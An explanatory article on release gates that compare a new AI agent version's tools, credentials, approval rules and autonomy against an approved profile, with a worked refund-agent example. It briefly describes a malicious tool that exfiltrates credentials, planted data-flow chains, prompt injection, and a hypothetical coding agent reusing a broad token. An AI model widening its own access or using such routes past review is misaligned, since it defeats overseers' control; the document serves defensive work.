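# Release gates for AI agents: checking new versions against an approved capability profile

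## What is a release gate for an AI agent, and what is it meant to stop?

A release gate for an AI agent is an automated step in a software pipeline that checks a new version of the agent against the approved profile, a versioned record of what the last approved version may access and do. The gate then lets the new version go live, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. An agent here is a language model and the software that connects it to tools, data and credentials and lets it act over several steps. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as one that reads a ticket or issues a refund.

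Ordinary software routinely goes through automated checks before release. Agents need an additional kind of check because their mistakes can do more than produce a wrong answer. As Dai, Openja and colleagues point out in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), an agent may run commands, modify files, call outside services or install software packages, and the damage can include leaked data and lost money. The possible damage depends heavily on what the agent can access, and a new version can access more than the old one did without anyone noticing.

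### What an agent version consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition of an agent but lists parts that most agents share. The model interprets requests and picks the next step. Instructions in plain language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for instance by writing to a database or making a payment. Controls around these parts consist of access restrictions, guardrails that catch unsafe behaviour, and rules about which actions need a person's approval, while logs record what happened.

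The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that agents use to discover and call tools offered by servers, which are separate programs that other people may run. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its developer kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP matters for a release gate because a developer can give an agent a whole set of new tools by adding one server to a configuration file.

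Data sources and credentials should also have their own entries on the list. A credential is the key or password the agent uses to log in to another system, and it sets the outer limit of what the agent could do there. If a tool named "read tickets" logs in with an administrator's key, only the tool's own code restricts it to reading tickets.

An agent version is one combination of all these parts. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the whole combination as the software under development. They note that a release baseline can include prompts, the packaged runtime environment, tools, permissions and approval policies. Changing any of these produces a new version, even if the program code stays the same.

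The example here is an invented customer-support agent, one of the common business uses that IMDA names. Version 1 reads support tickets, searches the product documentation and drafts emails, which a person then sends. Version 2 can issue refunds, sends email itself, uses a broader credential for the customer database, can no longer search the documentation and runs on a new model. Changes like these are ordinary. ThreeMoonsLab's *Agents Shipgate*, an open-source scanner for checking agents before release, comes with a refund-issuing support agent as its demonstration case.

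### Where the gate sits

In continuous integration, developers frequently merge their changes into a shared code base, and a server builds and tests the program each time. Continuous deployment then puts the result into live use with little or no manual work. Engineers usually call the two practices CI/CD and the whole sequence a pipeline. A gate is a point in the pipeline where a version must meet some condition before it can continue.

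*AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a five-stage pipeline for agents. The pipeline collects the source material, including prompts and test datasets as well as code; builds the package and runs unit tests; evaluates the agent's behaviour; scans for security problems; and deploys the agent. It stops any version that misses the thresholds for scores such as the task completion rate. AWS says a team can reach daily deployment of improvements this way. No committee could examine every version from scratch at that pace, which is a large part of the case for automating the first review.

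A release gate can have more than two outcomes. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, defines a deployment gate as a function with three outputs: deploy, block and manual review. Its inputs are the verdicts from a set of test scenarios and a measure of how much of the agent those scenarios exercised. A pass with enough coverage leads to deployment, and a failure leads to a block. An inconclusive result goes to a person, on the reasoning that teams may accept some uncertainty if a human has reviewed it.

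A gate that checks an approved profile can have the same three outputs, but it compares a description of the approved version with one of the candidate instead of using test results. The most important differences are widening changes, which add authority or remove a safeguard relative to the approved profile. Version 2 of the support agent contains several widening changes.

### Two meanings of "capability"

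The word "capability" has two meanings in this field, which causes a good deal of confusion. IMDA uses it as another name for an agent's "action-space", the range of actions that the agent's tools and their permissions allow. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses it in its subtitle, "Capability Is Not Production Readiness", to mean how well an agent performs. Someone who asks whether version 2 has "new capabilities" could mean either, and the two questions need different kinds of evidence.

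An agent's authority is what it has the permissions and connections to do, as determined by its tools, credentials and approval rules. Its ability is what the model can accomplish with that authority.

An agent's authority and ability can change independently. If version 1 gains only the refund tool, its authority grows but its model stays the same. If only the model is replaced, the agent has the same authority, but its drafts may get better or worse, and it may become easier or harder to fool with instructions hidden in a customer's message. Ability can also change without a new model. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which developers substantially improved agents' performance by changing only the harness, the software around the model.

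IMDA draws the line slightly differently. It separates action-space from autonomy, the degree to which an agent can decide how to pursue a goal, and includes human involvement under autonomy. Under that scheme, the move from drafting emails to sending them is mainly a change in autonomy. For a release gate, it makes more sense to count approval rules as part of authority. Version 2 no longer needs a person's approval before it emails a customer, and an organisation would want to know about that change however it is classified.

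A profile check covers an agent's authority. Tools, credentials and approval rules exist as configuration, so a program can compare two versions without running the agent. Ability can't be read from configuration in the same way. The profile can record that the model's name has changed, but learning what the change did requires running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record of an agent's authority. It similarly distinguishes this record, which describes the tools, data, approvals and credentials of a particular deployment, from a benchmark, which measures behaviour on selected tasks.

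Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A high test score is little help in judging whether a release is acceptable until someone also knows what the agent will be allowed to do. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, which promotes its makers' own review platform, argues that an agent that assesses creditworthiness from personal data without human oversight needs stricter treatment than a low-risk internal assistant. A short list of tools can also cover a wide range of actions. IMDA points out that an agent whose main tool is a computer with a browser can take any action a person could take with them. The profile might contain a single entry for that tool, and what the agent manages to do with it would depend largely on the model.

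### How version 2 gets through without a decision

The five changes in version 2 would probably not arrive together. Suppose they reach the code base over a few weeks, from different people.

Changes to what an agent can do may pass both code review and unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual functions. When a developer adds the refund function, which calls the payment provider, a colleague checks that it handles errors and refuses negative amounts, and the unit tests pass against a fake payment service. Changing the email setting from "draft" to "send" may take one word in a configuration file. Replacing the database credential may leave nothing for a reviewer to see, because it is kept in a secrets store outside the code repository, and the tests use a test database anyway. Whoever removes the documentation search also deletes its tests, and the remaining tests all pass.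 Switching to the new model changes a name in a settings file. Unit tests commonly use a canned reply in place of the model's output, and those tests give the same result whichever model the agent will run on.

After these changes, an agent that reads messages from strangers can pay out money and write to customers with no person in between. Each change had a legitimate reason and passed its checks, but nobody responsible for refunds ever agreed that the agent could spend money.

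Some careful reviewers would raise the question when the refund function first appears, but their job is to judge the code, and ordinary review doesn't require them to ask the finance department. If the refund tool comes from an MCP server, there may be no function to read. Such arrangements are common. Dai and colleagues studied 157 open-source agent projects and found 127 (80.9%) in which MCP servers, plugins or similar extensions can add tools for the model to call. ThreeMoonsLab makes a similar case for its scanner. It argues that once an agent can refund, email or modify a record, "every tool change becomes a release event", and that reviewers miss broad permissions and absent approval rules. But ThreeMoonsLab is a vendor arguing for its own product, and it gives no count of how often reviewers miss such things.

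Dutta and Moharir offer a more structural explanation. An agent's authority is spread across prompt templates, tool registries, access scopes, memory settings, deployment policy and approval rules, so it can expand while the model, application code and dependency list all look unchanged. A dependency list may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval, which is what changed between versions 1 and 2.

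Testing in real projects isn't reassuring either. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 87.3% of the projects they studied and security or safety tests in 60.5%. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read) or comparable attacks. These figures count tests present in the repository, whether or not they work. The projects were also popular and public, so a company's private agents could be better or worse tested.

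Xiong and colleagues measured how much of the code in ten widely used agents their existing tests run. They concentrated on the code that depends on the model's output, because that is where a model's choice turns into an action. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code and 41% of its branches, the alternative paths a program can take. The tests caught about a third of the artificial faults the researchers planted there. The share of lines run ranged from 5% in one agent to 93% in another, and the checks on tool actions and policies were generally among the better-tested parts.

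Better unit test coverage would catch more bugs, but it would not solve the problem with version 2. A unit test checks whether code does what its developer intended, and the developer of the refund tool intended it to issue refunds, so a perfect test suite would confirm that the agent can now spend money correctly. AWS lists relying on traditional unit tests alone as a mistake for agents, because such tests miss regressions in behaviour, and it proposes behavioural evaluation as the remedy. This helps assess the agent's ability, but an agent that picks the right refund every time would score very well even if nobody wanted it to have the authority to issue refunds.

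### What the gate is for

The gate is meant only to make a change in the agent's authority visible and force a decision before release. For version 2, the pipeline would stop and produce a short list showing that the agent can now issue refunds, send email without a person involved, and log in to the database with a broader credential. Someone responsible for those things must then decide. They might refuse, approve refunds up to a certain amount, or approve everything because the company had planned it all along. The gate has done its job in each case, because whether an agent should issue refunds is a business question that comparing two files can't settle.

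A tool can make a change visible without forcing a decision about it. Ge and colleagues note that AgentRiskBOM's comparison supports a review, but something else has to enforce the outcome. Similarly, the Agents Shipgate scanner runs by default in an advisory mode, which reports findings but does not fail the pipeline because of them. A team has to switch on strict mode before a critical finding stops a release. Otherwise, nobody has to read the report, and version 2 can go live despite its warning about refunds.

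## What does an approved profile record?

An approved profile describes one agent as one organisation has set it up, so two companies that use the same product need separate profiles. An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, is a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons that proposes a common profile format for agents at banks. They say no published standard yet covers how to state what a deployed agent may do, so the example below, a possible profile for version 1 of the support agent, uses illustrative field names.

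```yaml
agent: support-assistant
version: 1
owner: head of customer support
model: example-model-a, release 2026-05
prompt_hash: sha256:9f2c41...      # shortened
tools:
  - name: read_ticket
    side_effects: none
    risk_tier: low
    data: [support_tickets, contact_details]
    credential: customer_db_reader
  - name: search_docs
    side_effects: none
    risk_tier: low
    data: [product_docs]
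  - name: draft_email
    side_effects: saves a draft
    risk_tier: low
    data: [support_tickets, contact_details]
prohibited: [send email, move money, read payment_records]
credentials:
  customer_db_reader: read-only, ticket and contact tables
memory:
  contents: notes on the open ticket
  retention: until the ticket closes
autonomy: T2                       # a person approves every outcome
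approvals:
  outgoing email: support staff read it and send it
delegation: none
logging: [prompts, tool calls, searches, approvals]
```

### What each field exposes

The model entry records the model's name, because a new model may have different abilities and the old test results may no longer apply. The entry should also name the provider, because a change of provider can mean that customers' messages go to a different company.

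A prompt hash is a short string computed from the text of the agent's instructions. Any edit to the text changes the hash, so a gate can detect the edit without the profile having to include a confidential prompt. But removing a comma and removing "never promise a refund" both produce a new hash, so someone has to read the old and new prompts to see what the edit does. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* lists skipping approval for changes to prompts and guardrails as a common mistake, and recommends reviewing them the same way as code changes. It also helps to read the prompt alongside the list of tools. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to issue refunds when none of its tools can show whether the returned item has arrived.

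The tool entries show what the agent can change in the world. Each tool has a risk tier based on the harm it could do. Hsu and colleagues rank twelve classes of action, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading and drafting are near the bottom. Contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. Changing access permissions and creating or empowering other agents rank highest, since these can increase what the agent can do next. Version 1 only reads and drafts, while version 2 would also contact customers and move money. Even a low-tier tool can do harm, because a tool that only reads can still reach very sensitive data.

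Even if the agent can use only the tools on its permitted list, a list of prohibited actions is useful because it records which actions someone considered and refused. Adding one of them in a later version reverses a decision. The Python library agentguard, which enforces such lists while an agent runs, has separate fields for permitted and forbidden tools and blocks any tool that appears in both.

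Recording a credential's scope exposes any gap between what a tool should do and what its login allows. The entry should come from the database's actual permissions, since an account called "customer_db_reader" may well be able to write. Hsu and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which the policy specifies read-only access, the deployed credential can write, and the profile records the conflict.

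An agent that keeps notes between conversations could reveal one customer's details to another, and an instruction that an attacker plants in one message could influence the agent's later work. The retention entry limits how long these memory risks can last.

The autonomy level shows how much the agent does before a person steps in. Hsu and colleagues use five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts within set limits and nobody approves its actions at the time. At T2 a person approves every material action, and at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. One of their worked examples classifies an agent that drafts and recommends while an analyst approves every outcome as T2, and version 1 is similar. However, they require evidence that the human check works. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex,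 they would classify the agent as T3 regardless of its settings, so comparing configuration files can miss a change in autonomy level.

Approval rules need to specify the action, the approver and any exceptions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses before running a sensitive tool and continues after explicit approval, or after automatic approval if configured to do so. A profile that said only "approval required" would not show which kind of approval applies.

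Delegation matters because one agent may be able to use another agent's tools. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to book a flight, and it passes the job to a second agent with search and payment tools. A profile of only the first agent's own tools would omit the payment tool. agentguard gives the second agent only the permissions that appear in both agents' manifests, and limits how many times agents can pass a task on.

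The logging entry shows whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Switching off the logs counts as a widening change because it removes a safeguard, even though it gives the agent no new authority. Logging appears to be weak in practice. Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents on how well their logs and records would support an investigation. The coding agents did best, averaging 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from a document collection did worst, averaging 21.0.

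### How to draw data domains

A data domain is a labelled class of data that an organisation approves or refuses as a unit. A gate compares the labels, not the records, so the result depends on how the domains are defined. Suppose the company's customer database has 40 tables, including tickets, contact details, invoices and card payments.

If all 40 tables share the label "customer data", version 1 already has approval to read all of them. When version 2 gets its broader credential and can read card payments, its labels stay the same, so the data check finds nothing. Labels based only on secrecy have a similar problem. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), a system for working out an agent's capabilities from its code, uses the labels public, internal and secret. These labels suit its purpose of tracing leaks, but tickets and invoices could both be internal. A gate that used only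 these labels would miss the change if an agent approved to read only tickets started to read invoices.

Giving every table its own label causes the opposite problem. The gate would catch the access to card payments, but it would also stop a release because a developer had split the ticket table in two or added a list of product categories. If reviewers get several of these alerts a week, they will probably start to approve them without much thought, and could approve the one about card payments the same way.

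A reasonable rule is to separate two kinds of data if different people would have to approve access to them, or if a leak would do a different kind of harm. Under that rule, this database might have five or six domains. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) offers some starting categories in its guidance on documenting AI systems: personal data, freely accessible data, copyrighted material, sensitive data such as financial or medical records, and data related to national security. There seems to be no published measurement of how the choice of labels affects missed changes or needless reviews, so for now a team has to rely on judgement and adjust the labels as it goes.

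Someone also has to keep the labels up to date. A new table has no label at first, and the safe default is to treat it as unapproved. agentguard handles data sources this way. It blocks any source that the manifest doesn't list, so an empty list means no access.

Even good labels describe only where data is supposed to be. If a customer types a card number into a support message, the ticket domain now contains payment data, and an agent approved to read tickets will read it.

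### Declared, extracted or observed

A team can write the profile, a scanner can extract it from code and configuration, or monitoring software can derive it from what the agent does.

A declaration is the best source for what the organisation intends. Reading the code can reveal that a refund function exists, but not that the finance department refused to let the agent use it. However, a declaration can be wrong without anyone noticing. Santra and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns a forecast but also reads a file of credentials and sends the contents to an outside server. The model receives only the tool's description, so it can't detect this. They cite earlier studies of MCP tools in which the description and the code disagreed in 10% to 13% of cases. That figure is for individual tools, not whole profiles, but a team that fills in its profile from tool descriptions will copy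 the errors.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest in which a tool's publisher lists the tool's operations and permissions and signs the list. The signature shows who made the declaration, but the publisher could still be mistaken or lying.

Extraction derives the profile from the agent's code instead of relying on a description. *Minimal bill of materials generator for AI agents* describes AgentBOM, a scanner that searches a code repository for models, prompts, MCP configuration and risky capabilities without running the code. Santra and colleagues go further and trace how data moves between tools. In their example, one tool fetches news and leaves its access key in shared memory, and another tool later sends everything in that memory to a different server. Each tool looks harmless when a reviewer checks it alone. Their system uses conventional program analysis wherever that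 is enough to establish the facts. A language model answers only the narrow questions that remain, and it can't overrule those facts.

The system scored a macro-F1 of 98.3% on 24 agents that people had annotated by hand. Macro-F1 falls when a system misses something or reports something false. In 43 unmodified agents, the system found 123 paths that could lead to code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. These are strong results, but they come from the system's own developers.

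They also apply only to Python code that the system can read. Santra and colleagues exclude deliberately disguised code and remote components whose code is unavailable, and they mark anything the system can't resolve as unknown instead of safe. An agent that gets most of its tools from other companies' MCP servers could have many unknown entries. A scanner also can't tell from code alone whether a control works. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that a scan before deployment can flag a missing log or approval step but can't guarantee how the agent will behave once it runs.

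Observation requires neither descriptions nor source code. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that records which commands an agent ran, which files it read or wrote and which hosts it contacted, with a count for each. But the record leaves out anything the agent didn't do during the recording. A profile based on a week when nobody asked for a refund could omit refunds. Observation can also cause an existing mistake to be approved. If a badly configured credential had led version 1 to read payment records all along, a profile derived from its behaviour would list payment records as normal.

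The three methods would record version 2's changes quite differently:

| Change in version 2 | Declared by the team | Extracted from code and configuration | Derived from observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New refund tool | Appears if someone adds it | Appears if the function is in the repository; a remote server may show up only as an address | Appears after the first refund |
| Broader database credential | Appears if someone adds it | Usually missing, because the database holds the permissions | Appears once the agent uses the extra access |
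| No documentation search | Appears if someone deletes the entry | Appears | Looks the same as a tool that nobody needed |
| New model | Appears if someone changes the name | Appears if a settings file names the model | Appears if the logs include the model's name |

Security researchers who study phone apps have long faced the same choice, between reading an app's code and running it. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) explains that reading the code covers all the app's possible behaviour, including behaviour that may never occur, while running the app shows what it actually does. Researchers can therefore read the code to find suspicious paths, then run the app to narrow them down.

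For an agent, it makes sense for the team to declare the profile and then check it with a scanner and observation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) does this for single tools, comparing a tool's description with its observed effects and recording any mismatch, such as undeclared network access, for a separate policy to act on. Hsu and colleagues label every important field with its source. A value may come from a measurement, the deployed configuration, a signed document or a named owner's word, or it may be absent. A reviewer can then see when a value such as "read-only" is only the owner's belief.

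### How a profile differs from a bill of materials

Some of this information may already be in an AI bill of materials, which extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models and datasets. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to parts lists in manufacturing. If someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its programs contain that library.

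The G7 group's guidance of May 2026 sets out voluntary minimum contents for an AI version. Its seven categories of entries cover the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Parts of the guidance come close to an approved profile. The data flow entry can include outside services and the protocols that agents use to communicate, and the security entry can include access controls. The group considered a separate entry for a system's autonomy, which it thought might become more relevant as agents develop, but left it out.

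A bill of materials mostly describes what a system consists of, while an approved profile describes what it may do. Despite the word "agentic" in its title, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) has a schema with no section for tool permissions or approval rules. Its main sections cover software packages, their dependencies and the environment they run in. The profile can refer to the bill for package versions and training data instead of repeating them.

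### What the AgentRiskBOM tests found

Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM to work alongside existing bills of materials. Their June 2026 preprint describes ten groups of fields: the agent's identity, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, orchestration (the software that runs the agent's steps), autonomy and approvals, communication with other agents, audit logs, and the origin of the record. A team can mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another record. The accompanying software checks that a profile is valid, calculates a risk score, compares two versions and suggests controls.

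Profiles were written for 13 open-source agents, including the coding assistants Aider and OpenHands and the document-search tool PrivateGPT. All 13 fitted the schema, and for each of the three types of agent, the groups of fields were on average more than 75% complete. This is reasonable evidence that people can fill in the format, but weaker evidence about real deployments, because some of the 13, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, are frameworks for building agents. The credentials, data and approval rules of those agents depend on whoever uses the framework.

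The preprint then compares AgentRiskBOM with earlier bills of materials on 16 dimensions, with one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scores 14, compared with 1.0 for a software bill, 1.5 for an AI bill and 2.0 for a machine-learning bill. The choice of dimensions largely determines this result. The older formats earn points only for software dependencies, model metadata and dataset provenance. The other 13 dimensions are AgentRiskBOM's own subjects, such as approval gates and credential scope, and it gets full marks on all of them. Its software calculates two of these, a risk-rated comparison of versions and a "forensic readiness score". The scores for the older formats also look a little harsh. For example, an AI bill gets zero for communication between agents, although the G7 guidance lists multi-agent protocols as something to document.

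A similar problem affects the 52 risk scenarios, which fall into 14 categories such as prompt injection, memory leakage and missing approval. Dutta and Moharir checked whether each type of record has the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk, but didn't attack any agents. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for a software bill and 20.9% for an AI bill. But they chose both the categories and the fields, so a perfect score was likely.

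The risk score combines six inputs: autonomy, the most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. To check it, Dutta and Moharir wrote a second formula with different weights and compared the results. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that both formulas put the agents in the same order. The two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", in only 46% of cases, which would be six of the 13 agents. Seven agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which the preprint calls the high-risk quadrant, but the main score labelled only one of them "High". No human reviewers scored the agents, so it is unclear which formula is closer to expert judgement. The scores may help a team decide which agents to look at first, but a gate that blocked every agent above a certain label would rely on a fairly arbitrary threshold.

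In the test most relevant to a release gate, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each profile, 33 in total. The possible changes included adding a tool, raising the autonomy level, removing an approval step, disabling logs and switching the model provider. Their comparison program detected all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each.

This is weak evidence that a gate would catch dangerous changes in practice. Every test change edited a field already in the schema, and the program works by comparing those fields, so a miss would have been surprising and probably a bug. The preprint limits its claim to changes that the schema can represent. Catching all 33 changes is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a program that misses up to about 9% of changes, and that figure assumes that the test changes resemble the ones developers make.

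More importantly, the test changed the profiles, not the agents. If a developer gives the support agent a refund tool and nobody updates the profile, the old and new profiles match and the program reports no change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. A harder test would change the agents' code, credentials and server settings, produce new profiles by whatever method a team would normally use, and count how many changes showed up in the comparison. That would still leave a separate question, *How does a pipeline work out what a new version adds?*

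The preprint reports no false-alarm rate either. To measure one, the researchers would have had to make harmless changes too, such as rewording a tool's description or renaming a tool, and count how many the program flagged as risky. They describe only changes they considered relevant to risk. A program that flagged every edit as risky could also have detected all 33, but a team that releases a new version every day would soon stop reading its reports.

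## How does a pipeline work out what a new version adds?

Before comparing profiles, a pipeline has to produce one for the candidate, the version the team wants to release. It should build that profile from the candidate's code, settings and credentials, since a handwritten one may be out of date.

### The steps of the comparison

A typical comparison would have five steps:

1. Build the candidate's profile. The pipeline reads the code and configuration, gets a list of tools from each MCP server, and looks up each credential's permissions in the system that accepts it.
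2. Put both profiles in a canonical form, in which there is only one way to write each fact. Lists go in alphabetical order, each tool has one name, and default settings appear in full.
3. Replace wildcards and inherited permissions with the individual permissions they cover.
4. Compare the profiles field by field.
5. Label each difference as wider, narrower or unordered. "Unordered" is for changes such as a new model, which neither add nor remove authority by themselves.

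The canonical form prevents some false alarms, such as those caused by listing the same tools in a different order. It can also expose real changes. Suppose a configuration file never mentions approval because the agent's framework requires it by default. If an update to the framework reverses that default, the file stays the same but the agent loses a safeguard. A profile that includes the defaults will show the loss.

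When agentguard checks a web address against an approved one, it requires the host to match exactly. According to its source code, matching by plain text prefix would let an entry for "api.example.com" also match "api.example.com.attacker.net". The library compares the rest of the address one segment at a time, so "/v1" covers "/v1/reports" but not "/v1evil".

The permissions a wildcard grants can change even if its text stays the same. An entry such as "tickets.*" might cover reading and searching tickets when someone approves it, and also deleting them a month later. If both profiles contain only the wildcard, comparing them won't reveal the new permission. The pipeline should instead store the full list of permissions at approval and expand the wildcard again for each candidate.

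Inherited permissions are easy to miss for a similar reason. A database login that belongs to a group gains whatever permissions the group gains. Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, by McClintock and Dethridge, describes Capslock, a Google tool that works out what Go packages can do, such as read files or use the network. They found that 9% of Go packages have an indirect dependency that uses Go's library for running other programs. A developer who reads only the package's own code would not see this.

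The result also depends on which version the pipeline uses as its reference. Suppose the refund tool enters the code base on Monday with a warning that nobody acts on. On Tuesday, a comparison with Monday's code would no longer list the tool as a change, while a comparison with the last approved profile would keep listing it until someone decides what to do about it.

### Which direction counts as wider

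The labels in step 5 depend on a rule about direction. The one below is a simplification for explanation, and no standard prescribes it:

```text
tools:          new ⊆ approved
scopes:         new ⊆ approved
data domains:   new ⊆ approved
safeguards:     new ⊇ approved
model, prompt:  no order; any change triggers tests
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the new set is also in the approved set, so the new version may have fewer tools but no additional ones. Scopes are the permissions attached to credentials. For safeguards, such as approval rules and logs, ⊇ means that the new version must keep every safeguard the approved version had and may add more. When a check fails, the reviewer needs to see which tools, scopes or domains were added, or which safeguards are missing.

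Numbers follow the same logic. A maximum refund is a limit on authority, so raising it is a widening change.

agentguard applies almost the same ordering to delegation. Besides keeping only the permissions that both agents' manifests share, its function combines their lists of forbidden tools and takes the smaller of each numerical limit. A gate could use this function as a quick test. The gate would combine the approved manifest with the candidate's and check whether the result is the same as the candidate's. If it is, the candidate has gained nothing that the manifest can express. The test would give some false alarms, because the function compares permitted addresses as exact text. A candidate that narrowed its access from "/v1" to "/v1/reports" would fail.

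Comparing each field separately can miss a change in how the fields are combined. For example, an agent might have one tool that reads tickets with a read-only login and another that closes tickets with a login that can write. If a new version gives the reading tool the write login as well, the lists of tools and credentials stay the same, even though the reading tool has gained write access. The pipeline should therefore compare whole entries, each showing a tool with its credential and data, as well as the separate lists.

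A new version can also send data along a new route between existing tools. To test whether their system could find such routes, Santra and colleagues planted harmful chains of tool calls in agents' code. The system reconstructed the chains with an average score of 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model and at most 0.342 for methods that used only conventional code analysis. Although the developers tested their own system on chains they had planted, the results suggest that a profile could include the routes data can take.

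The safeguard rule can also miss problems and raise false alarms. If version 2 adds a refund tool without an approval rule, it still keeps every safeguard from version 1, so it passes the safeguard rule. The tool check flags the refund tool, but the reviewer also needs to know that it has no approval rule. A gate can catch this with fixed requirements. In ThreeMoonsLab's demonstration, for example, the scanner blocks the refund tool because the tool has no declared approval policy and no evidence that a repeated request won't pay the customer twice. A false alarm occurs when a team removes a tool together with its approval rule. The safeguard rule would report a lost safeguard, even though there is no longer anything to approve.

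### Version 1 and version 2, item by item

Applied to the support agent, the comparison turns five changes into nine lines:

| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | none | issues refunds | wider |
| Key for the payment provider | none | can make refunds | wider |
| Email tool | saves a draft | sends the message | wider |
| Approval of outgoing email | support staff read and send it | none | wider (lost safeguard) |
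| Database credential | ticket and contact tables | also invoice and card tables | wider |
| Data domains | support tickets, contact details, product docs | support tickets, contact details, payment records | wider (payment records); narrower (product docs) |
| Documentation search | present | none | narrower |
| Autonomy tier | T2 | T3 or T4 | wider |
| Model | example-model-a | example-model-b | unordered |

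The refund tool accounts for two lines because it needs a key for the payment provider. A reviewer should check that key separately, since it may allow more than refunds.

The change from drafting to sending also affects several lines. The email tool has a stronger effect, the approval rule is gone, and the agent no longer qualifies as T2. Someone still has to choose between T3 and T4.

Version 1's profile also prohibits sending email, moving money and reading payment records, and version 2 could do all three. If the candidate's profile still contains these prohibitions, it contradicts itself. If someone has deleted them, the safeguard check fails.

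Removing the documentation search gives the agent no new authority, though its answers may get worse. The pipeline can't classify the model change as adding or removing authority, so it sends the candidate for behavioural tests. Deciding whether any of the nine lines should stop the release is a separate step.

The line about payment records is the easiest to miss. Version 2 has no new tool for reading the database, and the tool that reads tickets may be unchanged. But that tool's login has changed, and the new login can read the invoice and card tables, which the company labels as payment records. A pipeline that worked out data access from the tools' names or descriptions would miss this new access.

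The pipeline should instead start from the credentials:

```text
data reach = the labels of everything that
             at least one of the agent's credentials can read
```

For version 1, the database login can read the ticket and contact tables, which gives two domains. The documentation search needs no login and adds a third. For version 2, the pipeline queries the database for the tables the new login can read, including any access it inherits from a group, and then looks up each table's label. The result includes payment records, which are not in the approved profile, so the check fails.

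This calculation gives an upper limit on what the agent can access. If the ticket tool's login can read invoices, the comparison lists payment data, even though the tool may contain only one fixed query that never reads an invoice. A developer could reasonably object that the agent can't see payment data, but the fixed query is the only protection, and a bug or a later edit could remove it. The upper limit is the better figure for a gate to use, because the team can usually remove the line from the comparison by issuing a narrower login.

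*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical case of the same kind. A company replaces credentials that cover a whole workspace with ones limited to the current task. Several releases later, a coding agent working from an old branch adds a connector and reuses a helper that supplies the old workspace-wide token. The list of tools would show the new connector, but not that it has access to the whole workspace.

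### Hashes and structural comparison

Comparing hashes of the two profiles takes the least compute. If the hashes of two canonical profiles match, the recorded fields are the same and the pipeline can skip the rest of the comparison. If they differ, the hashes don't show what changed, as is also true of prompt hashes, so a gate that relied on hashes alone would send every edit to a reviewer.

A structural comparison reads the fields and lists the differences, as Dutta and Moharir's program does for AgentRiskBOM profiles. Similar tools already exist for ordinary software. Capslock (2025) includes a command that lists the capabilities added between two revisions of a code repository. The capcheck tool from git-pkgs stores Capslock's results in a file and fails the pipeline if a later version has new capabilities.

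Such a gate may not need to stop many releases. McClintock and Dethridge found that less than 2% of version updates to Go packages introduced a new capability. They explain that a package's initial purpose usually determines what it needs to do, so a new capability is a useful signal. There seems to be no comparable figure for agents, and their rate may be higher because adding a tool is a normal way to improve an agent.

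A structural comparison can only find changes in the details the profile records. Suppose the refund tool gets an optional field that lets the agent choose which account receives the money. The agent can now send a refund to a stranger's account, but a developer would call the update compatible because the tool's name stays the same and every old request still works.

Compatibility and authority actually require opposite things here. An update is compatible if the new tool accepts every request the old one did:

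```text
compatible:        old requests ⊆ new requests
no new authority:  new requests ⊆ old requests
```

An update can stay compatible without widening authority only if the tool accepts exactly the same requests as before. A team that checks only for compatibility will therefore approve updates that widen authority.

*SchemaCaps* (2026) addresses this problem with a check of a tool's input schema, the machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. An update that increases the authority visible in the schema goes to a person for review. The alternative is to pin the tool, which means storing its exact definition and having a person review every edit. On existing tools, the SchemaCaps check required about half as many reviews as pinning the schema alone, and about a third as many as pinning the full definition.

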